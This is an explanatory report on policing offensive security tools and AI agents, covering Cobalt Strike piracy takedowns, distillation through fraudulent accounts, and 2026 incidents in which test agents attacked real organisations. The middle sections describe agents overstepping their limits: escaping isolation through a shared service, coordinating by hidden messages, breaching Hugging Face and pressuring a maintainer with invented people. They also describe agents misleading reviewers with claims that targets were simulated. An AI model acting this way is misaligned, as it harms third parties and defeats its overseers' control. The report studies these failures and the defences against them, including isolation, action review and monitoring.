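Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, has no such switch for copies on other people's machines. Penetration testers use Cobalt Strike to control computers they have broken into on a client's network. Fortra screens buyers, but for years pirates have removed the licence check and shared copies, which ransomware gangs and state-backed hackers use.

In March 2023, a federal court in New York let Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals share security information, disrupt servers that ran illegal copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Microsoft had linked ransomware spread with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led a police operation called Morpheus. Investigators gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal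 use of the tool, and the companies had taken down 593 by the end of the week, according to Europol.

Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike it observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The average time illicit servers stayed online also fell, to under a week in the United States and under two weeks elsewhere. Fortra was measuring its own success and could count only the copies it detected, and some attackers probably switched to similar tools. Even so, the campaign, which targeted servers and continued for years, had a much better result than the withdrawal of ARTEX, after which the number of ARTEX control panels grew.

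Investigators could try the same with ARTEX, since its control panels are also visible from the internet, but their legal position would be weaker. Fortra could complain that the pirates had infringed its copyright, whereas ARTEX's open-source licence allows anyone to copy the code, so a court would need evidence of what each server was doing.

In December 2026, Fortra took its most drastic measure and revoked every Cobalt Strike licence after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company didn't explain what AI had to do with it, how the attackers got in, or whether they had taken any licensing material. According to *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (Harrison, 2026), the replacement version works the same as the old one but rejects the old licences. Paying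 customers had to wait for new keys, which Fortra hoped to finish issuing within the week. The revocation would not have affected pirated copies that no longer check for a licence.

Cobalt Strike, often cited as a warning about vetted access to AI models, is only a partly valid comparison. Someone who steals a login to a hosted model has no copy of it, so the developer can cut them off in minutes, without a court or a police operation in 27 countries. The comparison works much better for an offensive harness that testers install on their own computers, and it would work best for leaked weights, because they have no licence check to remove.

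A hosted model is in one respect harder to police than Cobalt Strike, because only the developer or its cloud partner can see requests from a stolen account. Security firms around the world look for Cobalt Strike servers and report what they find. If the developer of a hosted model isn't monitoring for misuse, unauthorized use can continue until someone tells a journalist.

### Fake accounts and copied answers

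A customer can get around account closures by opening many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. This copying method, called distillation, also came up in the dispute over export rules. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

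Those figures come to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks. Someone checking the accounts one at a time would have seen little wrong with most of them. Anthropic said it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also said some of the traffic came through resellers, who run large numbers of accounts and sell access to people Anthropic doesn't serve.

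Distillation by itself is common and generally legal. The alleged wrongdoing is lying to get the accounts and breaking terms that forbid using the answers to build a competing model. The accusers have their own interests, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government wants American developers to stay ahead.

It is hard to say how much this has weakened the controls on offensive agents in particular. Anthropic's February complaint was about Claude's general abilities, such as programming and using tools, not about restricted security models. Fable 5 would block many questions about exploits from a rival with an ordinary account, so an account with Red Team Access would be far more useful to copy from. Moonshot's open model caught up with Mythos 5 in about five months, but its researchers could have done this without copying.

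Vetting makes the same scheme harder. Red Team Access allows 75 people per organization, so spreading the traffic over 24,000 approved users would take at least 320 approved organizations. Using fewer organizations would mean sending more requests from each, which would be easier to spot. But when Anthropic tightened its checks after the February campaigns, it named security research programmes, along with educational and start-up accounts, among the routes people had most often exploited to set up fake accounts.

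Sharing access is probably more common. OpenAI's hardware keys make it awkward to lend a colleague an account, but an approved tester can still type in a friend's request. A developer might notice an account suddenly working on unrelated networks, but a testing firm's account can show the same pattern in a busy week.

### Agents that exceeded their permission

None of these measures would have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. OpenAI's own staff, not a customer, were testing how well models with reduced safeguards, including an unreleased research model, could exploit software. Those researchers would almost certainly have passed vetting for trustworthiness and a legitimate purpose.

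OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet through a shared internal service. Some of their tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere and got into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and got hold of credentials for the company's messaging system. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

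Some agents recorded doubts in their written reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another held back until a different agent posted a "GO" message, then treated that message as permission. A few others read the messages, concluded that this was hacking and refused to take part.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage without realizing what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilding finished. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarm led to an investigation. OpenAI then stopped the tests, quarantined the research model and paused some of its training.

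Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access, as it normally did in security tests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

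Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

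AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people because the need for that instruction hadn't been clear. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond it. The prompt only partly excuses the behaviour, since Mythos 5 sometimes did the same with correct instructions. Staff discovered the activity after three days, when an alarm detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and contained it within about an hour.

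After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, the first in April. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the supplier that ran the test environment, had left it switched on. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in an environment supplied by Irregular.

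Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these cases had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was watching the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

All of these were tests run without some safeguards that customers would normally have, so they don't show how often a paying customer's agent would do the same. The tests still show why checking the customer isn't enough, because the check only determines who gives the agent its task, and the agents chose these targets themselves later. Approved specialists also use agents more like these testers than most users do, giving them hard offensive tasks for hours at a time with many of the filters relaxed.

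### Isolation, action review and narrow permissions

Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but they could use a service that did, and the agents reached the internet through it. OpenAI now wants its networks arranged so that breaking one service isn't enough to get out. AISI requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

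A penetration tester can't fully isolate the agent, because it has to reach the client's network. Suppose the five-person firm is testing a clinic. The firm can set its firewall so that the agent's machine reaches only the clinic's agreed addresses and the model's host. If the agent finds a password for the clinic's billing company, it can't log in from that machine. But if it takes over a computer inside the clinic, it may be able to reach the billing company from there, and the firm's firewall won't stop it. The clinic would have to block that route on its own network during the test.

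Reviewing an agent's actions catches some of what isolation misses. OpenAI ran Codex's automatic reviewer of risky commands on records from the Hugging Face incident, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI hasn't said how many the reviewer missed. In August, the company was "strongly encouraging" customers in its Daybreak programme to switch to reviewed mode, but didn't require it. An agent that runs thousands of commands overnight would be much slower if a person had to approve each one, so the choice is often between an automatic reviewer and no reviewer at all.

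An agent's explanations can mislead reviewers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. A reviewer that accepts "this is only a simulation" would have let many of these attacks through. It is safer to ignore the explanation and check the target's address against the list the client approved.

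Narrow permissions limit the damage when an agent reaches something it shouldn't. The clinic could give the testers an account that can't open patient records and expires on the last day of the test. Written limits also help. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around a test when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope.

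Training and instructions can make overstepping rare, but these agents run very often. OpenAI measured a 0.07% rate of attacks on off-limits targets for GPT-6 Cyber without written safety instructions. At that rate, a company that ran it 1,000 times would have about an even chance of at least one such attack. Ordinary jobs may trigger such attacks less often than that test did, but a large testing firm would still be unwise to rely on the model alone.

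Monitoring is meant to catch whatever the other controls miss. OpenAI has a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well it would detect the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this one happened. The method may also be getting weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

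An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A five-person firm running an agent overnight would need someone on call to respond to alerts.

### Monitoring and clients' secrets

A clinic may not want anyone else to read the records that monitoring depends on. Zero data retention protects the clinic if someone breaks into the developer's systems, but it also means the developer can't review past use.

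Old records have helped companies find incidents months after they happened. Anthropic found the April incident in late July by rereading old records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four more in October, including two that it rated "critical" and had discovered only months after they happened. Both companies were searching records of their own activity. Anthropic keeps customers' records for 30 days by default, so it might no longer have those of a similar incident at a customer three months earlier, unless something had drawn attention to it at the time. The 30-day default leaves enough time to investigate an alarm, but not to do the kind of search that found several of these cases.

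Anthropic says Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its planned system for monitoring records in the customer's own storage, is compatible with zero data retention. The customer could then keep the records for a year without giving Anthropic a copy. This should work well for an honest firm whose agent has misbehaved, since the firm wants to know what happened. It is less reliable with a dishonest customer, who might try to delete or alter the records. Sending Anthropic a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records would expose later changes.

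Automated monitoring also raises false alarms, so someone has to check the records. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated warnings by default. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't support that yet, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organizations that already have an exemption from data retention, which are the customers it can monitor least.

### Who can check compliance, and the penalties

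Each party sees a different part of what an approved user does.

| What needs checking | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is real | The developer | Says little about later conduct |
| Devices, logins and background checks meet the rules | Mostly the customer, who attests to them | Anthropic's published rules don't mention inspections |
| The system's owner agreed to the test | The owner | The developer seldom sees the agreement |
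| The agent stayed within its limits | The tester and the owner, from their logs; the developer, if it keeps records | Victims may not notice |
| The developer is monitoring properly | Outside investigators | Usually only after an incident, and by invitation |

Victims are a poor safeguard because they may not notice an intrusion. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. Outside investigators did more after the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examined the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic and AISI also turned to METR for independent reviews. These are useful checks on a company's account of itself, but nobody has published comparable audits of how approved customers use their access day to day.

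The usual penalty for a customer is losing access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Removal takes effect almost at once for a hosted model, though the customer keeps any exploits and findings it already has. Losing access may matter little to a criminal with another account but seriously harm a small firm halfway through a contract. Anthropic's published rules let rejected applicants reapply after seven days but don't describe how a customer can appeal against removal.

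Lawsuits and prosecutions are possible too, but they help little when an honest customer's agent goes too far, because the contract may not specify who pays and prosecutors would struggle to show intent.

Developers face less pressure than their customers. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the EU's AI Act allows much larger ones for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But these fines apply only if a developer breaks one of the law's requirements, and the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53. OpenAI responded by drafting a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding the existing laws would be a more durable solution.
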